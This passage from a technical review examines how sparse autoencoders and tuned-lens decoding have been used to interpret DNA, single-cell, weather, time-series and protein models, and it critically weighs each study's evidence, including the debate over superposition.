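Lindsey and colleagues predicted prophage locations by smoothing the feature's activations along the genome, merging nearby regions and discarding weak or short ones. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. The single feature scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural network trained to detect prophages from Evo 2's hidden states and about 0.79 for the best conventional tool. A score of 0.636 is impressive for a feature learned without labels,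 but the conventional tool is still the better choice for finding prophages.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be real prophages missing from the reference data. Lindsey and colleagues examined 305 regions that at least two DNA models had flagged but that the reference data didn't list, and judged 22 to be likely prophages. Most of the others had only weak signs of a virus or belonged to other kinds of mobile DNA, which resemble prophages in composition.

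Sparse autoencoders also find recognisable features in small DNA models, although the evidence is more limited. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a compact model of the human genome. Some features picked out a single nucleotide, such as cytosine. Others matched listed binding sites for transcription factors with fairly high precision but uneven recall.

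An untrained network would be expected to produce the nucleotide features too, and Guan and colleagues report no untrained control. The binding sites are a better test, but the list Guan and colleagues used comes from scanning the genome for known sequence patterns. A feature that matches the list detects a short string of letters, whether or not a protein binds there in a real cell.

*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, a 2026 review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, identifies the same general problem. SAE features in genomics often split one signal into fragments or merge several signals, and the evidence for their meaning is usually overlap with annotations. The review recommends changing the DNA sequence and checking whether the feature responds as its label predicts. For example, removing a supposed binding site should switch off the feature labeled as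 detecting it.

### Features in single-cell models

Kendiukhov found that attention maps from Geneformer and scGPT did not improve predictions of CRISPR experiment results beyond what simple gene properties achieved. The hidden states could still contain regulatory information that the attention maps lack. For *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov trained one SAE on each layer of both models, with 32 features active for each gene in a cell. This produced 82,525 working features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

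To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most strongly and tested whether they shared an entry in any of five databases of pathways, interactions and regulation more often than by chance. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's features and 29% to 34% of scGPT's had at least one label. One feature in Geneformer's first layer responded most to genes that control cell division, and another to genes that copy and repair DNA.

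These rates are hard to interpret because the atlas doesn't compare them with rates from an untrained network. Geneformer receives genes in order of expression, so even random weights could yield features that respond to a particular part of the list, and genes that often appear in the same part may well share a function. The share of labelled features in Geneformer was highest in the first two layers, where the network has done the least processing.

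Unlabelled features raise the same question here as in protein models. Kendiukhov grouped features that tend to be active together and found that 95% to 98.5% of the unlabelled ones shared a group with labelled ones. But each layer had only 6 to 12 groups, which together covered nearly all features, so almost any feature would have shared a group with a labelled one, as Kendiukhov acknowledges.

The atlas's most quoted result is that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are "invisible" to SVD, which Kendiukhov presents as confirmation of massive superposition. The test counted a feature as visible if its cosine with any of the 50 SVD directions that explain the most variance in its layer exceeded 0.7. At most two perpendicular directions can pass this threshold for the same SVD direction. Because the features in a layer are nearly perpendicular to each other, the 50 SVD directions could match only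 about 100 of the 4,608 features, or 2%, so a result of at least about 98% was guaranteed. "Invisible" is also misleading, because a linear probe could find each feature's direction, given the right labels.

Kendiukhov also describes Geneformer as storing at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70. But that count is a total across 18 layers, each with its own 1,152-dimensional hidden state. Within one layer the ratio is 4, which researchers choose before training, as with every SAE.

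| Network | Numbers in a hidden state | Features in the dictionary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | 320 | 10,240 | 32 |
| ESM-C, 6 billion parameters | 2,560 | 16,384 | 6.4 |
| HyenaDNA | 256 | 8,192 | 32 |
| Geneformer | 1,152 | 4,608 | 4 |
| scGPT | 512 | 2,048 | 4 |

Dictionary size therefore can't show how many concepts a network stores, so a test of superposition needs another measure.

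Kendiukhov next set 50 well-labelled features in Geneformer's layer 11 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's output changed for genes that fitted the feature's label and for other genes. The median feature affected the matching genes 2.36 times as much as the others, and one feature affected them 114.5 times as much. This shows that the features influence the output. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because a feature's label comes from the genes that activate it most, and removing a feature has the largest effect where it was active. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, so the typical feature had no specific effect on the matching genes. Kendiukhov had to run the scGPT test with every gene's expression set to the same placeholder value, so the result may not reflect how scGPT works on real cells.

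The test of regulation again used CRISPR experiments. For 92 of 100 genes, turning down the gene changed at least one feature in Geneformer's layer 11. For the 48 genes that code for transcription factors with known targets, Kendiukhov found that the changed features were associated with those targets in only three cases (6.2%).

Because training the SAE on a single leukaemia cell line might have limited its dictionary, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The number of successes in layer 11 rose to five of 48, but none of the original three was among them, which suggests that many of these successes are due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not the SAE. That is plausible and agrees with the attention results, but the experiment had little power to detect regulation. It used only 20 cells for each gene,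 and on average fewer than three of the 4,608 features changed. The list of known targets was incomplete, as in the attention tests.

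## Sparse autoencoders on weather and time-series models

A feature in a weather model is a pattern on a globe that changes every six hours. It has no words or database entries attached, and even a cyclone has no sharp boundary. To interpret it, someone has to recognise the pattern or compare it with a map of something already measured.

### What GraphCast's features follow

MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on GraphCast's hidden states after layer 8 of 16, using six-hourly weather data from 1979 to 2019. With one hidden state per mesh node, this gave them about 2.4 billion examples. The SAE they studied most closely represents each state of 512 numbers with 32 active features from a dictionary of 4,096.

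They first sorted the features by the periods at which their activity repeats. Averaging a feature's activation over the globe gives one number per time step, and a power spectrum shows how strongly that number repeats at each period. The spectra peaked at a year, half a year, a day and half a day. The half-day peak appears because a feature that responds to daytime conditions is active when it is day on one side of the planet and again when it is day on the other. They then mapped the periodic features to infer what they might respond to. One was active in dry regions in the early morning, another over the Amazon rainforest during the day, and a third along the belt of heavy rain near the equator.

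Two seasonal features matched the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and one in the Antarctic. GraphCast never receives sea ice as input, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that it infers the ice from other variables, though they note that they show only a correlation. The inference may also be easy, because air over ice is usually much colder than air over open water. A simple threshold on GraphCast's temperature input might outline the ice almost as well, but the study doesn't include that baseline.

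MacMillan and Ouellette also examined an untrained network, whose features had daily and yearly rhythms too. They compared maps of the 20 most active features from each network by eye. The trained network's features looked much more like weather, while the untrained network's mostly marked fixed regions. A cyclone or sea-ice score for the untrained network's best feature would have been stronger evidence.

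### One feature for cyclones

For cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used outlines drawn by volunteers as labels. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each feature, predicting from its activation alone whether a node lay inside a cyclone. The best feature reached an F1 of 0.48 on data from 2019 to 2021, compared with 0.01 for the best single entry of the hidden state. The feature's average activation also matched the map of where cyclones occur in every major ocean basin.

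The second figure may make the entries look less informative than they are. Only about one node in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, so even a low false-alarm rate sharply reduces the score. A probe that found 90% of those nodes and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would score about 0.02. MacMillan and Ouellette call 0.01 essentially random, but flagging half of all nodes at random would score about 0.0002. The feature faces the same imbalance, so its score of 0.48 is impressive and means that it rarely signals a cyclone where there is none. The comparison also favors the feature, because an SAE sets each feature to exactly zero on most nodes, whereas an entry of the hidden state always has some value. As with InterPLM, a linear probe on the whole hidden state would have been a fairer comparison than single entries.

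Results were weaker for other phenomena. For atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air), the best single entry reached 0.30 and beat one of the SAEs. MacMillan and Ouellette think this is because these bands follow water vapour so closely. For blocking, where a pressure system stalls for days, no feature in any SAE scored above 0.1. Blocks are defined partly by their persistence, and GraphCast receives only two states six hours apart, so it may not represent them as such.

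*Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* repeated the cyclone result with new SAEs and official storm records. The leading feature had a median F1 of 0.512 over 2,115 time steps. It responded weakly while Hurricane Dorian was forming in 2019 and reached 0.846 near the storm's peak. But across five SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, the leading feature's score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. Whether GraphCast seems to have a single cyclone feature therefore depends partly on the SAE.

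The same study measured how widely each attribute is spread over the dictionary, using an effective number that equals *n* when *n* features match the attribute equally well. It was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The intensity figure is hard to take literally because a feature is credited on that measure for doing better than one that is never active, which is very easy to do.

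### Strengthening a hurricane

To test whether GraphCast uses the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed it during forecasts of Hurricane Ida that started on 28 August 2021, as the storm began to intensify rapidly. At every six-hour step of the ten-day forecasts, they multiplied the feature's activation by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and let the remaining layers run as usual. They also added back the part of the hidden state that the SAE failed to reconstruct, because leaving it out would have changed the forecast even with the feature left alone.

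Increasing the factor strengthened Ida's winds and lowered its central pressure, and decreasing it did the opposite. With changes of 5% or 10% in either direction, or a 50% reduction, the storm followed roughly its original path and died out over land. A 50% increase produced a runaway storm that could not occur in a real atmosphere. Other cyclones responded similarly.

They then checked whether the edited forecasts still obeyed physics. One check was hydrostatic balance, which ties the spacing of pressure levels to the temperature of the air between them. The real data are only approximately balanced, with errors of around 0.1 °C at 500 hPa, so the forecasts can't be expected to do better. Another was conservation of mass, which requires air that converges horizontally to leave vertically. Both largely held except in the more extreme edits.

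The check most specific to hurricanes compares the wind with the pressure gradient that should accompany it:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v

Here Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, v the speed of the wind around the eye, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a factor for the Earth's rotation. If the wind 50 kilometres from the eye is 40 metres per second, the pressure surface at Ida's latitude should rise by about 3.5 metres per kilometre away from the eye. If an edit raises the wind to 50 metres per second, the slope should increase to about 5.5 metres per kilometre. The slope has to grow by more than 50% for a 25% increase in wind, so an edit that scaled both by the same factor would upset the balance. Wind and pressure stayed in balance for moderate edits.

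This is better evidence than most language-model edits can offer, because the result can be checked for coherence against the equation. But the result may still depend more on the rest of the network than on the feature. GraphCast learned from balanced atmospheres, so its later layers might restore the balance after almost any small disturbance, a possibility that MacMillan and Ouellette raise. Editing an unrelated feature by the same amount would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

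### Convection, vorticity and a feature tied to the mesh

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, ran such comparisons with the same SAE. They picked one feature associated with convection (rising, moist air) and one with vorticity (rotation) near the surface. In forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms, they reduced each feature to its usual level on storm-free days. Reducing the convection feature made the predicted fall in central pressure smaller by a median of 2.5 hPa, and reducing the vorticity feature made it smaller by 3.0 hPa. Doing the same to unrelated features made it smaller by less than 0.1 hPa. However, they matched the unrelated features on how often they are active over the whole globe, so some may have been barely active near the storms, leaving little to reduce.

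GraphCast usually underestimates the strength of such storms, and amplifying the features could correct this. With the best amplification factor for each storm, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51% for the convection feature and 42% for the vorticity feature. A forecaster wouldn't know the best factor in advance, so the table shows the results when Gu and Last chose each storm's factor using the other six storms.

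| Forecast | Median error in central pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Average error on the other six storms added back | 2.3 |

The convection edit now makes the forecasts worse, and the vorticity edit does about as well as a simple statistical correction that needs no access to the network's hidden states. Gu and Last also measured errors against an easy target, ERA5, whose central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. A forecast closer to ERA5 is therefore not necessarily closer to the real storm. The edits are more useful as evidence about GraphCast than as forecast corrections, because they locate part of its error in two identifiable features.

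MacMillan and Ouellette found several GraphCast features that have no meteorological meaning and instead trace the model's computational mesh. They call these features *grid-locked*. GraphCast's designers built the mesh by repeatedly splitting the faces of an icosahedron into smaller triangles, and nodes from the early rounds keep long-range connections that later nodes lack. It makes sense for a network to treat these nodes differently, but an SAE that treats all nodes alike has to use part of its dictionary to represent the difference.

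Gu and Last identified grid-locked features by rotating the weather to a different longitude and checking whether the activation stayed in place. Setting one of these features to zero raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%, two days into the forecast. Removing a feature that covers a similar area but marks land had almost no effect. Many other grid-locked features mattered much less. The 19% may overstate how much information the feature carries. It is active at the same nodes whatever the weather, so removing it gives the later layers hidden states they never normally receive. Replacing it with its average value would be a less disruptive test. Even so, an audit limited to features with physical names would have missed this one.

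Researchers have since trained SAEs on other weather models. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) released an SAE for each of the 48 transformer blocks in a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) questions the assumption behind ordinary SAEs that atmospheric features simply add up, and applies a modified SAE to a weather model called SONNY. The modified SAE found a feature for European heatwaves and one for typhoons in the western Pacific, and steering confirmed the typhoon feature. Ordinary SAEs also find cyclone features, so these examples don't show that the modification was necessary.

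### Chronos: every removal hurts

A feature can respond to cyclones and change the forecast whether or not the network uses superposition, which means storing more features than it has dimensions. The findings of two studies on superposition in time-series models seem to conflict.

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained SAEs at six points in a 710-million-parameter Chronos model. Each SAE had 8,192 features for hidden states of 1,024 numbers. Chronos has a 24-layer encoder that processes the history and a 24-layer decoder that produces the forecast. Mishra set encoder features to zero one at a time and measured the change in CRPS on records from electrical transformers. CRPS extends the absolute error to forecasts that give a range of possible values, and lower scores are better.

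All 392 removals made the forecast worse, and the largest effects were in the middle of the encoder. Mishra also labelled features by correlating them with properties of artificial series, such as trends, seasonal patterns and jumps in level. Across all six points, 82.8% of features got no label.

| Encoder layer | Features removed, one at a time | Median increase in CRPS | Largest increase | Features labelled | Features active |
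|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Middle | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Final | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 59.8% | 54.0% |
| Final, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 59.8% | 54.0% |

Mishra concludes that Chronos uses every feature tested, but the larger run suggests that almost all of the increase in error there came from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Unlike MacMillan and Ouellette, Mishra didn't add back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so each removal also replaced the hidden state with an approximation, which itself raises the error. The run's 200 removals all raised the error by nearly the same amount, with a standard deviation of only 0.03, and it is hard to believe that 200 different features matter equally. When the same number of features were removed together, the error only went from 3.59 to 3.58. If every removal includes this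 fixed increase, all 392 removals could look harmful even if most of the features did nothing.

A fixed increase in error can't explain the results in the middle layer, where removing one feature raised the error by 38.61 and the median increase was 1.26, so some features there clearly have a large effect. But when Mishra removed 64 features from that layer together, the error rose only from 2.61 to 25.32, a smaller increase than from removing that one feature. Some of the damage from a single removal may therefore come from leaving an unusual combination of features in the hidden state, which further removals partly undo.

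At the final layer, removing 64 features together reduced the error from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of data but make forecasts worse on transformer records. Chance is a simpler explanation. That run used 256 stretches of data with four sampled forecasts each, and the improvement disappeared in the larger run, with four times as many stretches and twice as many samples.

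Most of the 82.8% of features without labels may simply be unused, because in all three encoder layers the share of features with a label is close to the share that was active at all. The labels also need checking. In the middle layer, 1,024 features are labelled as detecting upward jumps and fewer than ten as detecting downward ones, which would be a strange imbalance in a forecasting model.

*Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) also reports sparse features in Chronos-2 that match coherent patterns over time. Like Mishra's labels, these matches show that an SAE can find recognisable patterns, which it could do even if the model had no superposition.

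### PatchTST: a larger dictionary barely helps

Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, tested for superposition more directly in PatchTST, a forecasting transformer that normally trains on one dataset at a time and so isn't a foundation model. Yıldırım used single-layer versions with hidden states of 16 to 128 numbers, trained on eight standard datasets. Their errors were close to the published three-layer version's on the weather and electricity datasets, and up to 16% higher on one of the datasets from electrical transformers.

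If the network packs many features into few neurons, a larger dictionary should separate more of those features. Yıldırım trained SAEs on the MLP's neurons with dictionaries 0.5, 1 and 4 times the number of neurons, then ran the network on the SAEs' reconstructions. The eightfold increase in dictionary size changed the forecast error by only 0.214% on average.

How much this means depends on the dataset. On the transformer data, deleting the MLP changed the error by less than 9%, so the dictionaries had little to recover. Electricity demand is the better test because deleting the MLP raised the error by 131% at the shortest forecast length. At that length, using the smallest dictionary raised the error by 3.28% and using the largest raised it by 2.89%. A dictionary with half as many features as the MLP has neurons therefore kept nearly everything the MLP contributed, which suggests that the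 MLP does not contain a large number of hidden features.

A larger dictionary might still help if the SAEs could use more features at once. They averaged about ten active features at most, and sometimes fewer than one. Yıldırım showed that a weaker sparsity penalty activates many more, but reported forecast errors only for the original setting.

Yıldırım also multiplied each of the ten most active features by five. The forecasts changed by an average of only 0.031 standard deviations of the series. This is evidence that no single feature dominates the forecast, but it is weak evidence for or against superposition, because a network with a separate neuron for every feature could be just as insensitive if several neurons did similar work.

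MacMillan and Ouellette's dictionaries for GraphCast, which allow a partial comparison, also spanned an eightfold range, from 2,048 to 16,384 features. When few features were active at once, the larger dictionaries reconstructed the hidden states no better than the smaller ones. But many features in the large dictionaries never became active during training, so a training failure could explain the lack of improvement. The cyclone feature was clearest in the smaller dictionaries, and MacMillan and Ouellette suspect that larger ones split it into separate features for different regions.

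### Why the two studies seem to clash

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Mishra on Chronos | Yıldırım on PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 1 |
| Numbers in a hidden state | 1,024 | 16 to 128 |
| Training data | many kinds of series | one dataset per network |
| Where the SAE is attached | residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Main test | removing features | enlarging the dictionary |

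A network trained only on electricity demand may have few features to store, and Yıldırım notes that a model with about 10,000 parameters can match PatchTST on the usual benchmarks. Chronos learned patterns from many fields, so it is more likely to compress them, even if forecasting data from electrical transformers requires only a few. PatchTST's results are therefore a poor guide to large pretrained forecasters.

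Where the SAE is attached may matter as much as size. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers close to full capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP, because the residual stream needs compression more and overlapping features everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Yıldırım looked where superposition is least likely, in the MLP, and Mishra looked where it is most likely, in the residual stream.

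But Mishra never measured superposition. Removing a feature can change the forecast even in a network where every feature has its own perpendicular direction. So the two results don't contradict each other. One suggests that a small forecaster's MLP has little hidden structure, and the other suggests that a few features in a large forecaster have strong effects.

The two studies conflict somewhat on how fragile these networks are. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that several leading forecasters have redundant components in their middle layers and kept working when researchers removed parts of them. Mishra, however, found the middle of the encoder most sensitive. The difference may come from what each experiment changes. Switching off a component removes only what it adds to the residual stream, while replacing the hidden state with an SAE's reconstruction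 changes everything earlier layers have put there.

### Superposition in language models, reconsidered

Language-model researchers have meanwhile begun to doubt the evidence for superposition that motivated SAEs. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features. The wider debate started in October, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

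Cammarata helped produce the original evidence, which came from an image-recognition network, InceptionV1. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost all the neurons in its last layer seemed to be such mixtures. Cammarata now blames these mixtures on the network's architecture and weak tools. After retraining the network with more modern components but the same size and data, Cammarata found that at least 99% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes provided a more direct test of superposition, which predicts that smaller networks will combine unrelated things. The smaller versions instead had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

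For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job. The estimate depends on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch.

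More systematic work followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts that a Qwen model selects separately for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons had a single dominant role, but some had several. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 models with the same limit on the rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. A larger model can therefore be sparser and still give researchers far more neurons to examine for each prediction.

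*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely, because the first answer was John the Ripper and the second was John the evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

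These findings concern neurons inside the MLP. The "neurons" that did badly at detecting cyclones in GraphCast and annotated concepts in ESM-2 were entries of the hidden state, where even Linsefors expects compression, so the findings don't overturn those comparisons. They do change how to read the PatchTST result, because Yıldırım contrasts forecasting with language, where superposition was thought to be well established. If MLP neurons in language models are also mostly free of superposition, finding little of it in a forecaster's MLP is no longer evidence that time series are different from text.

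## Decoding the prediction at intermediate layers

The logit lens decodes a hidden state with the model's own output layer, so it can directly test whether the model iteratively refines its prediction across layers. Probes and sparse autoencoders instead describe the hidden state in terms that researchers choose beforehand or work out afterwards.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Layer ℓ of a network with a residual stream adds its output F(ℓ) to the hidden state h(ℓ):

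h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

After the last layer L, a language model rescales the result and multiplies it by an output matrix W. This gives one score, or logit, for each token:

logits = Norm(h(ℓ) + F(ℓ) + … + F(L)) W

The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers would have added:

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = Norm(h(ℓ)) W

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2 in nostalgebraist's original post, *interpreting GPT*, but works less well on many later models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that for BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

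They identified two causes, bias and drift. Bias arises because the remaining layers may change the hidden state in a consistent way. If they usually add 3 to some entry, for example, leaving them out makes the decoded predictions wrong in the same way for every input. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, those of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters differed from those of one 75 times larger by only 0.0068 bits. Drift means that the same information can lie along different directions in different layers. The output matrix is fitted to the directions of the last layer, so it decodes earlier layers incorrectly.

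Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, corrects both problems with a learned matrix A and a learned vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A h(ℓ) + b)

The matrix converts one layer's directions into those of the last layer, and the vector stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers. Together they form a *translator*. Training adjusts only the translator, not the network's weights, to minimise the KL divergence between the decoded probabilities and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Because the target is the model's own output, including its mistakes, extracting facts that the model never uses in its prediction does not help the translator match it, whereas extracting such facts can help a probe match the true labels it is trained on.

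Some researchers still prefer the plain version. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses it because a tuned lens compensates for what later layers do. If a later layer's contribution is roughly a linear function of the current hidden state, the translator can learn that function, and the prediction decoded at the earlier layer then includes computation the model hasn't done yet. This matters a great deal for weather models.

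### Translators for three weather models

A weather model's decoder turns hidden states into maps of temperature, wind and pressure rather than words from a vocabulary. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) applied the tuned lens to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather, a model that forecasts 24 hours ahead and took roughly a hundredth of the computing power to train. These models have 16, 48 and 32 layers (which the paper calls processor blocks), respectively, between encoder and decoder. Each translator is again a matrix and a vector, the same at every location on the globe. Beylich and colleagues trained the translators on model runs from 2020, minimising the squared error between the translated hidden state and the one the decoder normally receives.

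The method needed little adaptation for GraphCast, because the model's hidden state stays the same size throughout. GraphCast also has hidden states for the edges of its mesh, but the decoder doesn't use them, so the translators can ignore them.

Aurora and ArchesWeather were harder to decode because a state from the middle of a U-Net has the wrong shape for the decoder. Both models also have *skip connections*, which carry the output of the first group of blocks directly to a much later point. To decode the state after block 15 of ArchesWeather, Beylich and colleagues used one translator to convert it into the kind of state that the model's upsampling step takes as input. They ran that step, attached the skip connection's output, and used a second translator to prepare the combination for the decoder. States from the coarsest part of Aurora need three translators and two upsampling steps.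 Using a single translator to go directly to the final state worked less well because it lost the fine detail carried by the skip connections.

Forecasts decoded from the middle of Aurora or ArchesWeather therefore also draw on the output of the first few blocks, so a good forecast from Aurora's block 20 doesn't show that the state after that block contains all the information in the forecast. GraphCast has no such connections, so its results are the easiest to interpret.

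### What the decoded forecasts show

Decoding without translators failed. The error was much higher than with translators at every depth in all three models, and the maps showed outlines of the mesh or attention windows along with impossibly large values. With translators, the error fell with every block except one early in Aurora. The decline was roughly linear overall in GraphCast and Aurora, but in all three models it was steepest at the start of each stage (a run of blocks at one resolution).

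Beylich and colleagues tested the method on 48 forecasts from the same year they had used for training. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain the results, because a GraphCast translator has about 263,000 parameters and was trained on nearly 48 million node states.

To compare variables, they divided the error of each decoded forecast by the error of a persistence forecast, which assumes that the weather stays as it is:

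relative error = MSE(decoded forecast, truth) / MSE(latest input, truth)

Here MSE is the mean squared error. The first row of the table gives this ratio for most variables when the forecast skips every processor block. The next two rows show how closely the change predicted by that shortened forecast matched the full model's.

| With no processor blocks | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
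| Error relative to persistence | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation with full forecast, 500 hPa geopotential | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with full forecast, temperature at 2 metres | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

These forecasts are surprisingly good, given that skipping the processor blocks prevents distant mesh nodes from exchanging information. But the encoder still combines nearby grid points, and it receives two successive states of the atmosphere, the location and the time. That seems to be enough to predict that a large wave in the jet stream will move downstream, or that the ground will warm after sunrise. GraphCast's inputs also include incoming sunlight, which may explain its high score for temperature.

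Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting, beyond converting data into and out of the network's format. Going from persistence to this first forecast reduces the error more than any single processor block does. An analysis of the processor alone would therefore miss much of how the model produces its forecast. For instance, researchers found GraphCast's cyclone feature with sparse autoencoders attached halfway through the processor, where the hidden state already includes whatever the encoder computed.

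It is less certain how much the encoder and decoder contribute to these forecasts, because the forecasts also pass through a translator that isn't part of the model. The translator was trained to predict the final hidden state, and even a linear map can extend a trend from two time steps, so some of the forecasting may happen in the translator. A linear regression on the raw inputs around each location would have shown how much of the improvement is easy to obtain, but Beylich and colleagues don't report one. Their result does show that much of the short-range forecast can be easily extracted from the encoder's output.

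### Large scales before small ones

Subtracting each decoded forecast from the next shows what each block changed. Early blocks of GraphCast made broad, smooth corrections, and later ones made small local adjustments. In one example, the largest changes to 500 hPa geopotential shrank from about 300 m²/s² in the first blocks to about 40 in the last. Near-surface winds along fronts appeared early, and several later blocks sharpened them.

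Beylich and colleagues summarised the scale of each change by its average wavenumber, weighted by the strength of the change at each wavenumber. Patterns with wavenumber ℓ are roughly 20,000/ℓ kilometres across. For geopotential in GraphCast, the average rose from 13 to 71, which means the patterns shrank from about 1,500 kilometres across to 280. The average also rose from 27 to 107 in Aurora and from 12 to 25 in ArchesWeather, although Aurora's changes jumped back to larger scales at the start of its coarsest stage. In all three models, pressure patterns approached their final form early and humidity patterns late.

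Physical balance followed a similar order. Away from the equator, the effect of the Earth's rotation nearly cancels the pressure force, so large-scale winds blow almost parallel to lines of equal pressure. This is called geostrophic balance. Departures from it are measured by the ratio of the unbalanced part of the wind to the balanced part. For patterns larger than about 1,000 kilometres, the ratio was 0.2 or less from the start in GraphCast and Aurora, while in ArchesWeather it fell from 0.3 to 0.2. For smaller patterns, the ratio fell by about 30% during processing and ended close to its value in ERA5.

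Part of this order may come from the method. A translator trained with squared error tends to average over whatever it can't predict, which removes fine detail. An early forecast could therefore look smooth even if the early blocks were already processing fronts in a form the translator couldn't decode. The decoder learned to produce realistic atmospheres, so it might restore large-scale balance to almost any input. Beylich and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss features that no affine map (a matrix plus a vector) can translate. The results show the order in which affine maps can decode the forecast, which may differ from the order in which the blocks compute it.

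### Protein models

A protein model's output layer already gives probabilities for amino acids, so the lens needs little adaptation. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 models from seven families, including ESM-2 and ESM-3. They trained translators on about 435,000 protein sequences and tested them on 40 others. For models that fill in hidden amino acids, they scored only the hidden positions.

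The decoded probabilities generally moved closer to the final ones at deeper layers. The top amino acid often matched the final choice well before the last layer, so later layers mostly changed how confident the prediction was. But early agreement is easier with only 20 amino acids than with a vocabulary of thousands. A translator could ignore the hidden state, always output the average frequencies, and still match the model's top choice whenever the model defaults to a common amino acid such as leucine, so early agreement is informative only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

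Laboratory data can test the decoded predictions without relying on the model's final answer. Siji and colleagues used each layer's decoded probabilities to predict the effects of mutations in the 217 experiments in ProteinGym. They scored each mutation as the log probability of the new amino acid minus that of the original. Predictions generally improved with depth. In ESM-2, they improved little over the first half of the layers, and in the larger versions they levelled off towards the end. In ESM-3, they barely improved until after the first 60% of the layers.

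This test used the plain logit lens, so the poor early scores may mean only that the output layer couldn't read those layers. For ESM-3, a second experiment that didn't use a lens gave results consistent with those scores. Siji and colleagues skipped individual layers at some positions and measured how much the hidden states at other positions changed later in the network. In most model families, skipping late layers had little effect, but in ESM-3, skipping the earliest layers had the least effect. ESM-3's hidden states were also very similar whether it received only a protein's sequence or only its structure, until about 60% of the way through the network. Siji and colleagues suggest that the early layers bring the two kinds of input into a common form, and that most of the prediction happens later.

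### When a middle layer beats the last one

The comparison of protein and text models by Hart and colleagues gives a different picture of depth, in which the last layer is often not the best one to use. They began with attention. Before normalisation, they approximated the score that position *i* gives to position *j* as a sum of three terms:

score(i, j) ≈ a(i − j) + b(j) + c(i)

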